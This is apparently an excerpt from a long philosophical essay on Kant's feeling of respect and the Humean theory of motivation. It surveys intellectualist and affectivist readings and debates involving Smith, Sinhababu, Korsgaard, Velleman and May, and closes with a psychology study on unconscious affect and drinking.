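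But intellectualists have trouble explaining why Kant calls the feeling an incentive. At 5:75 he says that the law produces a feeling "conducive to the influence of the law upon the will". Ware asks why Kant would say this if recognizing the law were enough to motivate us. Ware adds that Kant argues before the chapter on incentives that the law determines the will. The chapter is supposed to explain how the law also becomes an incentive for beings like us, and Reath's reading leaves it with little to explain. Kant also tells people to strengthen their moral feeling (6:399), which would be odd advice if the feeling were a by-product that didn't help motivate them.

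Reath could reply that recognition humbles self-conceit, and that the feeling helps only in the sense that this humbling removes an obstacle. This is a reasonable account of 5:79, where Kant talks about weakening a hindrance, but it works less well for 5:75, where he says that the feeling itself helps the law.

McCarty divides moral motivation into two stages. First the law determines the will, and then a feeling of respect follows, which determines the choice to act if it is stronger than competing motives. This gives him a simple explanation of moral failure. A shopkeeper who sees that he owes a refund and keeps the money did feel respect, but his greed was stronger.

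Sargentis (2012), in *Moral Motivation in Kant*, defends a similar account using a distinction from the *Groundwork* (4:427) between a motive, which is an objective ground for willing something, and an incentive, which is a subjective ground for desiring it. The law is the motive, and it produces the feeling, which is the incentive that produces the act. At 5:76 Kant denies that respect is the incentive to morality, and Sargentis plausibly explains that calling it that would suggest a feeling that existed beforehand and happened to favour morality. If this is right, the passage intellectualists rely on most does not count against the affectivists.

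The affectivists' main difficulty is that Kant did not want duty to depend on inclination. If the shopkeeper refunds a customer only when a feeling is strong enough, his honesty seems to rest on his temperament, just as a kind man's generosity may rest on his mood. Affectivists can answer that the law produces respect in everyone who recognises it, so nobody needs to be born warm-hearted to feel it. They can also cite a footnote in the *Groundwork* (4:413n) where Kant distinguishes taking an interest in an action from acting from interest. A shopkeeper who refunds a customer so that she will come back is acting from interest. If respect moves him, he wants to refund her, but not as a means to anything else.

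These are good answers to the objection about inclination, but they don't show that the shopkeeper is free. If the strongest feeling always determines what he does, his choice depends on how strong his feelings happen to be. Kant says in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:213) that impulses can affect human choice but not determine it.

Jeanine Grenberg, another affectivist, tries to keep the feeling without treating it as a mechanical force. Tizzard quotes her view that feeling has a "nascent intentionality", meaning it is directed at an object. Grenberg later went further and argued that people rely on the feeling to recognise the law's authority. *Feeling and Moral Motivation in Kant* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) reports her view that they do this by paying attention to a familiar experience, the conflict between what would make them happy and what they ought to do.

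This is hard to reconcile with 5:76, where Kant says that the feeling does not serve to appraise actions or ground the law. Tizzard also objects that Grenberg and others include so much in the feeling that it no longer looks like an affective state. If the shopkeeper's respect includes his recognition that he owes the refund, Reath could agree that respect moved him.

### The driver who slows down

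Ware raises a further problem for anyone who thinks that the feeling motivates. He imagines a driver who wants to speed but sees a police officer and slows down to avoid a fine. Holding back is slightly unpleasant for her, because she isn't doing what she wants. But this frustration comes after she has made up her mind, so it doesn't make her slow down.

The pain in Kant's account looks very similar. The law checks the shopkeeper's wish to keep the money, and this hurts. But if the law has already checked his wish, the pain comes too late to explain why he goes to the till. The same doubt applies to a pleasant feeling, since he might feel pleased with himself only because he has decided to pay. Ware calls this doubt "motivational effect skepticism". Hume's doubt is about whether reason can produce a motive at all. Someone could grant that reason produces feelings and still doubt that they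 are the right kind to move anyone to act from duty.

Ware's answer depends on what the shopkeeper is aware of. Unlike the driver, he is humiliated as well as frustrated, because he realises that he had been treating his own profit as though it alone decided what he should do. But he also sees that he gave his wish this authority and is free not to, which raises his opinion of himself. Ware concludes that the humiliation and the elevation have the same object, the shopkeeper's own rational nature. He thinks the pleasure of this self-respect gives the shopkeeper an interest in acting on the law.

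On this account, the feeling can at least come early enough to motivate. The driver is frustrated because she has given up speeding, whereas the shopkeeper can feel, before he decides to return the money, that he is able to. But it doesn't follow that the feeling influenced his decision. Reath could accept Ware's whole description and say that the awareness of freedom moved the shopkeeper, while the pleasure merely came with it. Ware denies that recognition is enough to motivate, but he relies mainly on passages such as 5:75, which are good evidence of what Kant thought but much weaker evidence that Kant was right.

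Ware accepts that the feeling motivates, so he is closer to McCarty than to Reath. But he criticises McCarty for relying entirely on a "battle of forces" model, in which respect and greed are like two teams in a tug of war and an outside observer could predict the winner by comparing their strengths. Ware agrees that feelings vary in strength, but objects that we cannot learn from their strength how the shopkeeper experiences them. For example, fear of a trading inspector might move him towards a refund as strongly as respect does, but only respect involves seeing that he owes the refund.

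Patrick Frierson, an authority on Kant's psychology, thinks both points of view are legitimate. Radhakrishnan reports that Frierson accepts Reath's account of how things look to a person deciding what to do, but not as the only account. A psychologist observing from outside could describe a causal sequence in which the shopkeeper recognises the law, feels respect, wills the refund and makes it. So Frierson gives the feeling its causal role in the outside description, where Ware thinks we can say least.

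Radhakrishnan objects that neither Frierson nor Grenberg can explain Kant's claim that we know about respect a priori. The objection is fair, because observing people shows only what they usually feel, and reflecting on our own experience shows even less about everyone else. Radhakrishnan proposes instead that morality is possible for human beings only if they have moral feeling. That would make the feeling indispensable, but the proposal depends on Kant's attempt to derive the feeling from the law, and his inference that checking an inclination causes pain is doubtful.

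### The feeling as part of the recognition

Reath and McCarty both assume that recognising the law causes the feeling. Guevara rejects this assumption in *Kant's Theory of Moral Motivation*, holding that the feeling is the affective side of the recognition itself, as it occurs in agents who have senses as well as reason. Similarly, if a man plays an old answering machine tape and hears his late mother's voice, recognising the voice and being moved by it may be one experience rather than a cause and its effect.

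If the feeling is part of the recognition, as Guevara reads Kant, it cannot come too late to motivate. This reading also fits the footnote in the *Groundwork* where Kant describes respect both as an effect of the law and as a consciousness of being subject to it. It fits less well with a phrase Sargentis quotes from 5:75, where Kant calls respect the effect of "consciousness of the moral law".

But Guevara's reading doesn't show that the affective side of respect helps to motivate people. When a red billiard ball knocks another into a pocket, its redness is an aspect of the ball but doesn't contribute to the effect, since a white ball would have done the same. Guevara would need a separate argument that recognition moves people partly because of how it feels. He ties the feeling to agents with senses, so a purely rational being could presumably recognise the law without it, as Kant thinks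 a holy will does.

Guevara also thinks that the affective side of respect is fundamentally positive, although Kant says that our immediate experience of the law is humiliating. If Guevara is right, respect has the positive valence that a sentimentalist is looking for.

Tizzard rejects the choice between thought and feeling, arguing that we can't separate what a moral thought represents from its power to move someone. On her view, respect is the form that reason gives to our capacity for feeling, much as Kant held that space and time are the forms in which we perceive things. On this account, we can't attribute the shopkeeper's action to thought or feeling alone. Her view is close to Bromwich's claim that moral beliefs can motivate without an independent desire. If she is right, a sentimentalist could accept that feeling is always involved, but couldn't treat it as something separate that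 reason lacks.

### An encouragement rather than a push

According to Walschots (2024), in *Incentives of the Mind*, most Kant scholars now agree that feeling plays some positive part in Kant's account of moral motivation. Philosophers in other fields often still assume the intellectualist reading. Walschots quotes some who say that neuroscience counts against Kant, because thoughts do not seem to control moral behaviour without the help of desires. If the affectivists are right, this is an objection to a view Kant didn't hold.

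Walschots objects, however, that affectivists tend to confuse feeling with desire. Many of them describe respect as a force that moves people to act, and some simply call it a desire. But Kant thought that cognition, feeling and desire are three basic capacities of the mind, none of which reduces to another. He also used "desire" in an unusually active sense. To desire something is to start trying to bring it about, so someone who would like a clean kitchen but stays on the sofa has only a wish. If respect were a desire in this sense, everyone who felt it would act on it unless something stopped them. Yet Kant thought that even a hardened scoundrel is aware of the law, and so feels respect for it.

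Janelle DeWitt separates feeling from desire by treating respect as a value judgment that starts an action. Walschots replies that her account merges feeling with cognition instead.

For an alternative, Walschots turns to Alexander Baumgarten, whose *Metaphysics* Kant used as a textbook. Baumgarten said the "incentives of the mind" are impelling causes, which encourage a desire without making it inevitable. He thought these causes are perceptions of something as good or bad, and that people always choose the option with the greatest total weight of causes in its favor. Walschots argues that Kant changed this theory by making incentives feelings and by leaving people free to act on them or not. So the shopkeeper's recognition of the law inevitably produces respect, and respect encourages him to make the refund. But he desires to make the refund, in Kant's active sense, only once he chooses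 to act on that respect.

Kant almost certainly had Baumgarten in mind, because he gives Baumgarten's Latin term when he defines "incentive" at 5:72. The evidence that he also adopted the idea of an impelling cause is weaker. Much of it comes from students' lecture notes, which often leave unclear whether Kant is giving his own view or Baumgarten's. Walschots also admits that Kant never makes this part of his theory explicit.

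Kant says that respect is neither pleasure nor pain, which makes it hard to see how it could encourage anyone. The lecture notes suggest an answer. In 1782–83 he reportedly said that "pleasure" is too narrow a word, because the understanding can be dissatisfied with what best satisfies the senses, and that he preferred to speak of satisfaction and dissatisfaction. If respect is a satisfaction of this wider sort, it could have a valence without being a pleasure.

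Walschots can explain how the shopkeeper could feel respect and still keep the money, which is difficult for anyone who thinks that respect produces action by itself. It is less clear why the shopkeeper makes the refund in the cases where he does. Two shopkeepers might feel the same respect and greed, yet only one might refund the money. On Walschots's account the difference lies in a free choice, which Kant thinks nobody can explain. The feeling therefore matters less than most affectivists want, because it doesn't determine what the shopkeeper does.

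### What Hume and Kant put first

Some scholars think this emphasis on feeling brings Kant close to Hume. Walschots (2024), in *Kant and Hutcheson on the Psychology of Moral Motivation*, mentions A. T. Nuyen, who says that Kant adopts Hume's view that a passion motivates every action. Walschots also cites an earlier work in which Stephen Engstrom says Kant agrees with Hume that reason is "perfectly inert", because Kant thinks the law must affect feeling before it can become practical.

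On the affectivist reading, Kant and Hume do both think that a feeling helped to get the shopkeeper to the till. But they explain the feeling in different ways:

- Hume: he already has a passion, such as a regard for honesty. He judges that a refund is what honesty requires, so he comes to want to make one, and does.
- Kant, as affectivists read him: he judges that he owes a refund. The judgment produces respect, respect leads him to want to make the refund, and he does.
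- Kant, as intellectualists read him: he judges that he owes a refund, and this moves him to make it. The feeling of respect is a by-product.

Kant thinks that a moral judgment can produce a motivating feeling in someone who had no earlier concern for it to build on, and Hume thinks that no judgment can. Hume agrees that feelings often follow judgments, as when a person who dreads toothache comes to want a dental appointment, so the disagreement is not about which state occurs first in time.

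This is why Hume and Kant can both call the shopkeeper's motive a feeling and still disagree about whether reason can move him. Suppose a psychologist could record everything he felt, and found a faint feeling after he noticed the mistake and before he opened the till. Hume would call it a calm passion and Kant would call it respect. To decide between them, we would have to know whether he would have felt it if he had never cared about honesty, his customers or his good name. It would be very hard to find such an adult to test, and even harder to be sure we had found one.

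Hume and Kant also disagree about what is wrong with a shopkeeper who keeps money he should refund. If he has made no mistake about the facts and has no passion that favours a refund, Hume can call him dishonest but not unreasonable. Kant would say he is acting against his own reason.

Engstrom (2015), in *Reflection and Reason in Hume and Kant*, argues that the two philosophers start from different ideas of what reason is. Hume thinks reason only compares ideas and discovers relations between them, so it cannot favour one end over another. Kant thinks reason also unifies our judgments. In Engstrom's example of ordinary knowledge, the things a person knows cannot conflict with each other, and other people must in principle be able to agree with them. He thinks we hold our judgments about what to do to the same two standards.

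If the shopkeeper judges that he may keep the overpayment, for example, he has to accept that his supplier may keep an overpayment from him, and suppose that other people could freely agree with him. If he thinks he is entitled to the money just because he is the one who has it, his judgment fails on both counts. Engstrom says the humiliation in respect comes from this kind of conflict. The shopkeeper finds that his claim to special treatment conflicts with a standard he was already using, so he is not just afraid of what others will think.

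This helps to explain how a judgment could matter to someone without a prior passion, since anyone who makes judgments is already committed to the standard. It also shows that Hume's claim that reason is inert depends on a narrow idea of reason, which Kant does not share. But a follower of Hume can reply that a person might notice an inconsistency in his judgments and not care. Even if the shopkeeper draws the conclusion the standard requires, he still has to act on it by opening the till. Engstrom's argument makes it easier to see how reason could move someone, but it doesn't prove that reason does so.

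Kant, as affectivists read him, also may not be able to say that reason moves people. Sargentis thinks that only the feeling has motivating force, so moral knowledge alone moves nobody. He therefore calls Kant an externalist, someone who thinks that motivation has to come from something other than the moral judgment. But if a match lights a fuse and the fuse sets off a firework, the match still set off the firework. In the same way, reason could move the shopkeeper by producing respect in him. Sargentis accepts that knowledge and feeling cooperate to some extent, so the dispute is partly about which of them should be described as moving the person.

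Hume's best response is that recognising a duty could not have made the shopkeeper feel respect unless he was already disposed to feel it, and this disposition looks like a concern he had all along. Kant accepts that people need such a disposition, since he counts moral feeling among the natural predispositions that make them receptive to duty. But he denies at 5:75 that respect depends on any earlier feeling that favours morality. He could say that being able to feel respect is like being able to feel embarrassed, which is not itself a desire. The comparison is limited, because the disposition to feel respect reliably helps to get people to do their duty. That makes it very hard to distinguish from a standing desire to do one's duty, in the functional sense of "desire".

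## Whether acting on reasons needs a desire to act on reasons

A present-day follower of Hume can give up Hume's faint impressions and keep what philosophers call the Humean theory of motivation. On this theory, the shopkeeper who refunded an overcharged customer wanted something the refund would achieve, and he did not come to want it by reasoning alone. A sentimentalist may hope to conclude from this theory that people who act on reasons do so out of a desire to act on reasons, and that this desire is a feeling.

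### The two premises

Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, used direction of fit to argue that nobody acts without a desire. Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, thinks a theory needs more than this to deserve Hume's name. If reasoning could create desires without starting from one, he says, reason would be the master of the passions and not their slave. He therefore adds a second premise, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

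1. Every action needs a desire, and needs no other state of mind except a belief about how to satisfy it.
2. Reasoning can give a person a new desire only if it starts from a desire they already have. So beliefs alone never produce a basic desire, meaning one that does not derive from another.
3. So anyone who acts on a reason has a desire that fits it, and this desire goes back to one that reasoning did not produce.

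Sinhababu's second premise matters because of a puzzle in Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994). Three claims each seem plausible but cannot all be true: moral judgments are beliefs, moral judgments move people by themselves, and no belief can move people by itself. The first premise alone leaves a solution open. The shopkeeper's judgment that he owes a refund could be a belief that gives him a desire to pay it, and the desire could then move him to act. Smith offers a solution of this kind, but the second premise rules it out.

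Even if both premises are true, the conclusion is weaker than the sentimentalist needs. Everyone at a bus stop is waiting for a bus, but they need not be waiting for the same one. Similarly, everyone who acts on a reason may have some desire that fits that reason, without all of them sharing a single desire to act on reasons.

### Nagel's motivated desires

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel accepted that there is a desire behind every intentional act but denied that this supports Hume. His argument, quoted in Pigden's *A Niggle at Nagel*, distinguishes unmotivated desires, such as hunger, from motivated desires, which people reach by deliberating. Philippa Foot, who took up the argument, gives the example of a man who goes shopping today because otherwise he will be hungry tomorrow. The man does want to avoid being hungry tomorrow, but according to Nagel, the presence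 of such a desire "simply follows from the fact that these considerations motivate me". We credit the man with the desire because the thought of tomorrow's hunger motivated him to shop, so we cannot use the desire to explain why that thought motivated him.

Nagel would treat the finder's case in the same way. The finder wanted the owner to have his wallet, but that may only mean that she acted because it was his. If so, premise 1 is true but hardly matters.

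Pigden thinks that this argument has misled a generation of philosophers, including Foot, John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy. He objects that a desire can be a real cause even when we can be sure it is present. For example, a man with sunburn must have been in the sun, because that is part of what "sunburn" means, but the sun still burned him. If "wanting" is also a word for a kind of cause, as Pigden believes, then when we infer the finder's desire from her action, we are inferring what caused the action. Nagel would then have refuted a bad argument for the Humean theory but not the theory itself.

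Pigden is right about this, though the bad argument is common enough to be worth refuting. A Humean cannot support premise 2 by pointing out that a desire is always present when someone acts, because the desire would also be present if reasoning had produced it. Nagel's argument does not show that motivated desires are unfelt, either. On his way to the shop, the man may begin to look forward to tomorrow's soup. His reasoning would then have produced a feeling as well as a desire, much as Kant thought reason produces the feeling of respect.

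### Korsgaard on failing to respond to reasons

Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about Practical Reason*, separates two doubts about whether reason can guide action. Content scepticism is doubt about whether reason can determine which ends people should pursue. Motivational scepticism is doubt about whether reason could move people to act even if it did. Korsgaard, a Kantian, argues that the second doubt depends on the first. If the only reasons are those that serve people's desires, nothing else can move them as a reason. But if there are other reasons, a person who ignores one may simply be irrational.

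Russell's *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism* explains how Korsgaard reaches her conclusion. She agrees with Humeans that a reason must be able to motivate people, but she takes this to mean that it must motivate them in so far as they are rational, and people often are not. A patient may want to get well, know that the tablets in her cupboard would cure her, and leave them there. Hume has to say that she does not really want to get well, or that she wants something else more. Korsgaard thinks that grief, rage or illness may be stopping the patient from responding to a reason she recognises. A shopkeeper who sees that he owes a refund and is unmoved could be failing in the same way, so his indifference does not prove that he had no reason to pay.

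Russell replies that Korsgaard has explained only why people sometimes fail to act on reasons. Dampness may explain why a match did not light a log, but "because it was dry" is a poor explanation of how flames make dry wood burn. Korsgaard says that people need no special mechanism to act on reasons, just as they need none to believe the conclusion of a sound argument. Russell objects that a belief does not have to set anyone's body in motion.

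This is a fair demand, but Humeans have trouble meeting it too. Korsgaard imagines a being that can work out the means to its ends but is not motivated to take them. It wants to be well, sees that the tablets would make it well, and does nothing. Humans are usually not like this, but having ends and beliefs cannot explain the difference, because the imagined being has both. Something in us has to take us from wanting the end to wanting the means, and Russell's Humean explains that transition no better than Korsgaard explains hers.

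It is less clear that Korsgaard rejects premise 1. Bernard Williams argued that reasons must connect with something already in a person's motivational make-up, and she answers that this make-up could include a capacity to respond to pure practical reason. Velleman (1996), in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, reads her as allowing that reasons influence a person through a motive, provided that the motive makes the person rational and isn't one of their ordinary ends. Such a motive would be a desire in the functional sense, though nothing in her argument implies that it is felt.

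### May's case for beliefs that produce desires

May (2019), in *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*, attacks the second premise. He describes a man who goes on a meditation retreat and realises that he is a bit of a jerk. The man boasts, steers conversations towards himself, and seldom asks about other people's problems. Once he is convinced that this is a moral failing, he wants to change. May thinks the new conviction can produce the new desire, even if the man's earlier wish to be moral was weak or absent, whereas a Humean will say that he wanted to be a good person all along and has only learned how.

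May accepts that people often have the earlier desire, but denies that the evidence requires us to assume one every time. He also argues that moral beliefs are well suited to motivate people. The belief that smoking near children is wrong, unlike the belief that second-hand smoke causes cancer, represents something as bad, as a desire to avoid it does. May calls both the moral belief and the desire "valenced". A sentimentalist needs a stronger sense of the word, because a belief can represent smoking near children as bad without being at all unpleasant to have.

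Some of May's evidence that people care about their moral beliefs comes from experiments by the psychologist Daniel Batson, in which participants could flip a coin to decide whether they or someone else got a reward. Among those who flipped, the result favoured the participant around 90 per cent of the time, so many must have cheated. Yet those who cheated rated what they had done as moral, unlike participants who took the reward without flipping. May concludes that the cheaters were not purely selfish, because a purely selfish person would not have bothered with the coin. They wanted the reward and also wanted to be able to justify taking it.

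This looks like a concern for reasons, though a corrupt one. But it does not favour May over the Humean, because May says that people ultimately care about doing what is right as such, and that is just the sort of standing desire from which Sinhababu's explanation would start. To support critics of premise 2, an experiment would have to show that the concern came from a belief, and Batson's participants presumably had theirs before the experiment began.

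The example of the man on the retreat is no more decisive, since both sides can describe him in their own terms. May's argument defends his own view better than it refutes the Humean's. He shows that a belief could do what the Humean says only a desire can, so the Humean needs some positive evidence of the desire. In an earlier paper, *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment* (2018), May adds that people can also make the opposite mistake to the one Hume suspected, since they reason quickly and unconsciously and may take the result for a passion. He allows, however, that motivation may need something besides cognition even if mature moral judgment does not.

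### Sinhababu's testable desires

Sinhababu wants the Humean theory to be true in more than the functional sense of "desire", so he describes what else a desire does. People are pleased to learn that something they want has become more likely and displeased to learn that it has become less likely, roughly in proportion to the strength of the desire and the size of the change. Vividly picturing the thing has similar effects and temporarily strengthens the desire. Desire also directs attention, so a hungry man who walks into a kitchen notices the pie on the table rather than the grain of the wood.

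Sinhababu says we would have reason to reject the theory if people did not have the experiences it predicts. If the finder wanted the owner to have his wallet, the theory predicts that she would notice the house numbers more than the colours of the doors, and that she would be a little dismayed if she found the house boarded up. But nothing on her walk made success more or less likely, and she was picturing her dinner rather than the owner's face. The theory therefore does not predict that she would have felt anything, so her report is not evidence against it.

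Sinhababu's main test is the feeling of obligation. A teacher has promised to return his students' papers tomorrow, but friends invite him to a party. He might say, "I'm doing what I have to do, not what I want to do." Sinhababu explains the contrast by distinguishing two kinds of desire. A positive desire brings delight when things go well and disappointment when they go badly, whereas an aversion brings relief or anxiety. The teacher has a positive desire to go to the party, so it seems exciting, and an aversion to breaking his promise, so the thought of facing his students without their papers makes him anxious. Sinhababu argues that we need aversions anyway to explain why someone surrounded by bees is anxious and not merely disappointed.

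T. M. Scanlon, who denies that every motive is a desire in the ordinary sense, describes someone who has to give a friend unwelcome news and has "no desire to do" so. Sinhababu treats this case the same way. He replies that the person lacks only a positive desire, and is probably averse to leaving the friend uninformed.

A second teacher never seriously considers going to the party. He is mildly disappointed to miss it, but marking the papers seems necessary, and he acts on the motive he feels less strongly. This teacher is closer to the finder. Sinhababu thinks his aversion to breaking an obligation stays calm because "breaking an obligation" is too abstract to picture easily, and because a reliable person does not spend time imagining a failure that is not going to happen. Sinhababu compares this to an offer of $100 to jump from a fourth-floor window. Most people would refuse without fear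 because they would not even imagine the fall, but their desire to live would still make them refuse.

This is the best account so far of how a strong motive can be quiet, because it also predicts when feeling should appear. The feeling should have appeared if the second teacher had imagined his students' faces, or if the finder had met the owner searching the platform. A person who reliably did the right thing but felt no dismay or relief, even with the victim in front of them, would be a problem for the theory. A defender might explain away any such person by saying that the images were not vivid enough, but a tester could guard against this by choosing the images in advance.

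These tests bear on premise 1 much more than on premise 2. If reasoning gave the teacher his aversion to breaking promises, he would be just as anxious about his students as if he had always had it. To support premise 2, the Humean has to show that the desire was there first. Sinhababu tries to do this with a case that Stephen Darwall used against Hume. Roberta, who grew up sheltered, sees a film at university about the suffering of textile workers in the American South. She is shocked, and decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets for a boycott. Darwall thinks her awareness of the suffering moved her without the help of any earlier desire. Sinhababu says her shock shows that she already had a relevant desire, since people are shocked to learn that the world is worse than they thought only if they wanted it to be better. He adds that a man who despised the workers could watch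 the same film, understand it equally well, and look for a summer job intimidating them.

The shock is real evidence, but someone like May can say that Roberta's belief that the workers were being wronged produced both her shock and her wish to help. Sinhababu answers that both sides already need desires to explain hunger, thirst and lust, so it is simpler to explain Roberta with a desire as well. As with Qu's defence of Hume, simplicity can only decide between explanations that are otherwise equally good. The man who despised the workers does not settle the question either, because he and Roberta may differ in a desire or in whether they believe that the workers deserve better.

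Sinhababu's comparison with hunger also fits some motives better than others. *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons* (Sinhababu 2016) compares a hungry person who sees strawberries with a kind person who sees a pedestrian with a broken leg. Neither pays attention to whether the birds are singing. The hungry person becomes impatient if the queue is slow, and the kind person if her phone takes a long time to start up. Described this way, kindness looks like a desire, and the paper briefly says the same of justice and honesty. But the comparison works because the injured pedestrian, like the strawberries, is easy to perceive. A concern for reasons in general has no such object, so it should be the calmest desire and the hardest to test.

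### Velleman's desire to act in accordance with reasons

The theories so far leave open whether anyone has a desire to act on reasons as such. David Velleman has argued that everyone who acts has one. He began with a problem in the usual Humean account of action, on which a desire and a belief cause a person's body to move. *Agency and Alienation* quotes his 1992 description of the problem as "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind". For example, if a shopkeeper's honesty is stronger than his greed, the account explains how it causes his hand to open the till but leaves out the shopkeeper's decision to open it.

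Velleman's answer in 1992 was that one of the shopkeeper's motives, a desire to act in accordance with reasons, fills the role we attribute to the shopkeeper himself. This desire adds its force to whichever other motive seems to have the best reasons behind it. When we say that the shopkeeper threw his weight behind honesty, we are describing what this desire did. He can stand back from his greed and ask whether to act on it, but he cannot stand back from his desire to act on reasons in the same way, because in asking whether he has reason to act on it, he is already exercising it.

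In a 1996 paper, Velleman points out that a desire to do whatever reasons support would be empty by itself. Nobody can hunt for something described only as "the quarry", or play a game knowing only that the object is to win. Likewise, nobody can follow reasons without some idea of what makes a consideration a reason. A follower of Hume who counts a concern for reasons as a passion faces the same problem.

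Velleman looks for the missing aim by comparing action with belief. Someone with no inclination to believe what seems true about a topic is not forming beliefs about it, so evidence gives reasons to everyone who has beliefs. Similarly, reasons for sacrificing a pawn apply to every chess player, including one who hopes to lose to a sensitive eight-year-old, because he has to keep playing the game to lose it. Velleman suggests that action has such an aim too. If a child knocks a glass off the table, your hand may shoot out and catch it before you know what is happening. If an older child throws you the glass and shouts "Here, catch!", you make the same movement under your conscious control. Velleman tentatively proposes that every full action aims at this control, and that considerations are reasons because they bear on it.

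On this proposal, the concern for reasons is part of being an agent, not one motive among others. Velleman calls the aim "subagential", meaning that a creature must have it before it can have ends of its own. If so, the aim is not an optional taste, but it is also too general to explain the finder's honesty. A second passenger who checks that nobody is looking, weighs the risk and pockets the cash acts under conscious control just as much as she does. If both have the aim, it cannot explain why the owner's claim moved her but not him.

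Kennett's reverence for reason is supposed to be a moral motive, so it has to be richer than the thin aim that all agents share. It must include taking certain facts, such as who owns a wallet, as reasons. This richer concern is one motive among others, and people plainly differ in how much they care about being able to justify what they do. A defender of Kennett can say that the richer concern grows out of the thin aim, but the fact that all agents share the thin aim doesn't prove that they all have the richer concern.

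### The regress

If the finder needed a desire to act on reasons before a reason could move her, it may seem that she also needed a desire to act on that desire, and so on without end. In that case she could never have acted on her reason to go to the letterbox.

The Humean can answer that a desire moves a person directly, rather than by giving him something further to consider. A thirsty walker goes to the tap because he is thirsty, without asking himself whether to act on his thirst. Lewis Carroll made a similar point about logic in an 1895 dialogue. A tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but refuses to draw the conclusion until Achilles writes down, as a further premise, that the conclusion follows. When he does, the tortoise asks for another. A reasoner must at some point draw the conclusion without adding a premise, just as an agent must at some point act without adding a desire.

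This answer saves the Humean theory but weakens one argument for it. If a desire can move people without help from a second desire, we cannot assume that recognising a reason needs such help. Korsgaard's imagined being lacks a disposition to go from an end to the means. Giving it a desire to take the means to its ends would not cure it, because that desire would only add another end. The being would see that swallowing the tablets was a means to that end and still do nothing. We can call the missing disposition a desire in the functional sense, but it does not work like the being's other desires. A rationalist can say that people have a similar disposition to go from recognising a reason to acting on it.

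Velleman faces a similar regress about control. If an action is behaviour that a person takes control of, and taking control were itself an action, the person would have to take control of that too, and so on. He therefore says that taking control, like catching the falling glass by reflex, is something people do that is not a full action.

Desires about desires raise a related worry. Scanlon describes the head of a philosophy department who, when making decisions for the department, treats his own interests as irrelevant rather than weighing them and finding them too light. Sinhababu says that the head is averse to letting his interests decide, and knows this aversion is strong enough to stop him, so acting on them does not seem to be a real option. "What we know we cannot attain, we do not weigh," he writes. Scanlon had already objected that a desire about one's other desires is just one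 more desire, with no special authority over the rest. Sinhababu replies that it needs only strength, not authority, to explain what the head does. That explains the head's behaviour, but knowing that he will resist his interests is not the whole of his attitude. He also thinks they should not count, and would presumably still think so on a day when he was not sure of resisting them.

### Whether a desire to do right is a fetish

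In *The Moral Problem*, Smith attacks the idea that good people are moved by a desire to do what is right as such. He notes that when a good person changes her mind about what is right, her motivation usually changes too. For example, a woman who gives money to a donkey sanctuary may decide that she ought to give it to a food bank instead, and then want to do so. One explanation is that she has always wanted to do the right thing, whatever it turned out to be. Smith objects that she would then care about hungry people only as a way of doing right. He thinks good people care directly about honesty, fairness and the welfare of others, and that caring only about rightness is a fetish.

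In philosophers' terms, a person may want to do what is right *de dicto*, under that description, or *de re*, meaning she wants to do the particular things that are in fact right. A desire to act on reasons as such is also a *de dicto* desire, so Smith's charge seems to apply to it. The finder sounds rather peculiar if she returned the wallet because the balance of reasons favoured it, and not because it was the owner's.

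Smith is right about a person who has no other moral concern. But someone can want to do right and also care directly about other people, and May thinks both are good motives. A doctor who does not know whether to tell a frightened patient the full truth may care about the patient and also want to find out what is right. This is not fetishistic, and since she does not yet know which act is right, she cannot simply want to do that act. The desire to do right is also useful when direct concern is missing. Kant's grieving man has no sympathy left, and Hume's borrower may owe money to someone he dislikes. We would normally think better of them if they still wanted to do what they should.

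Smith's charge is about whether the motive is admirable, not whether people have it. It would be embarrassing for Kennett if the core moral motive were a fetish, but a fetish can still move people. The charge also gives little support to sentimentalists, because Smith himself explains the woman's change of heart by saying that, if she is rational, judging the food bank to be the right choice gives her a new and direct desire to support it. Smith keeps the first Humean premise, but this explanation conflicts with Sinhababu's second.

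### Which of these desires are feelings

Everyone discussed here can agree that a person who acts on reasons has a desire in the functional sense. For Nagel, saying that she has this desire may be only another way of saying that she is moved. Korsgaard can treat it as a capacity that belongs to being rational, Smith and May think that a moral judgment can produce it, and Velleman makes it part of agency. None of them says that it must be pleasant, unpleasant or felt, or that it involves the body as an emotion does. Velleman uses "inclination" for motivational states of every kind, so his claim that agents must have an inclination towards control is not about how they feel.

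The difference between emotion and desire is easy to miss because some philosophers use "affective" for both. *Humean Moral Motivation*, which defends the Humean theory, describes an affective state as "emotional or desire-like".

Only Sinhababu connects the desire to act on reasons with valence. If he is right, a person who cares about reasons is disposed to be pleased or displeased when the prospect of acting on them changes, or when she vividly imagines failing to. That gives the affect thesis more content than Hume or Kant gave it, because we can check it without first accepting the theory. But a person can have the disposition without feeling anything at the time, and Sinhababu himself says that people often meet their obligations without any feeling of obligation. He also counts the pleasure and displeasure among the desire's effects, so they may be only signs of what moved her.

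Sinhababu presents all this as a truth about human beings, and thinks agents with a different psychology are possible. So even if every test supported his view, he would have shown only that affect accompanies the human concern for reasons. Other kinds of agents might still be able to act on reasons without it.

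## Evidence from unfelt emotion and loss of drive

The affect thesis would be false if some people reliably acted on moral reasons without any affect. Nobody seems to have found such people. But psychologists and neurologists have found cases in which one part of motivation seems to occur without another that normally accompanies it. These cases are the closest thing to a test of what Hume and Kant say about unnoticed feelings.

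### Drinking more without feeling different

In *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005) tested whether a reaction that people do not notice can change what they do. A sentimentalist might attribute such a reaction to the finder of the wallet. In the first study, 39 undergraduates rated their thirst and then classified faces on a screen as male or female. Just before each of these faces, another face appeared for 16 milliseconds, too briefly to recognise. Each participant was shown eight of these brief faces, which were all happy, all angry or all neutral. Participants then received a pitcher of lemon-lime Kool-Aid and could pour and drink as much as they liked. They rated their mood and arousal either just before or just after the drink.

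Participants who were much thirstier than average drank an estimated 46 ml after happy faces, 29 ml after neutral faces and 12 ml after angry ones. They did not report feeling any different. If anything, their mood was slightly better after the angry faces, though the difference could easily be chance. When the researchers later asked them to pick the hidden face from a pair, participants were right 51.6 per cent of the time, about as good as guessing.

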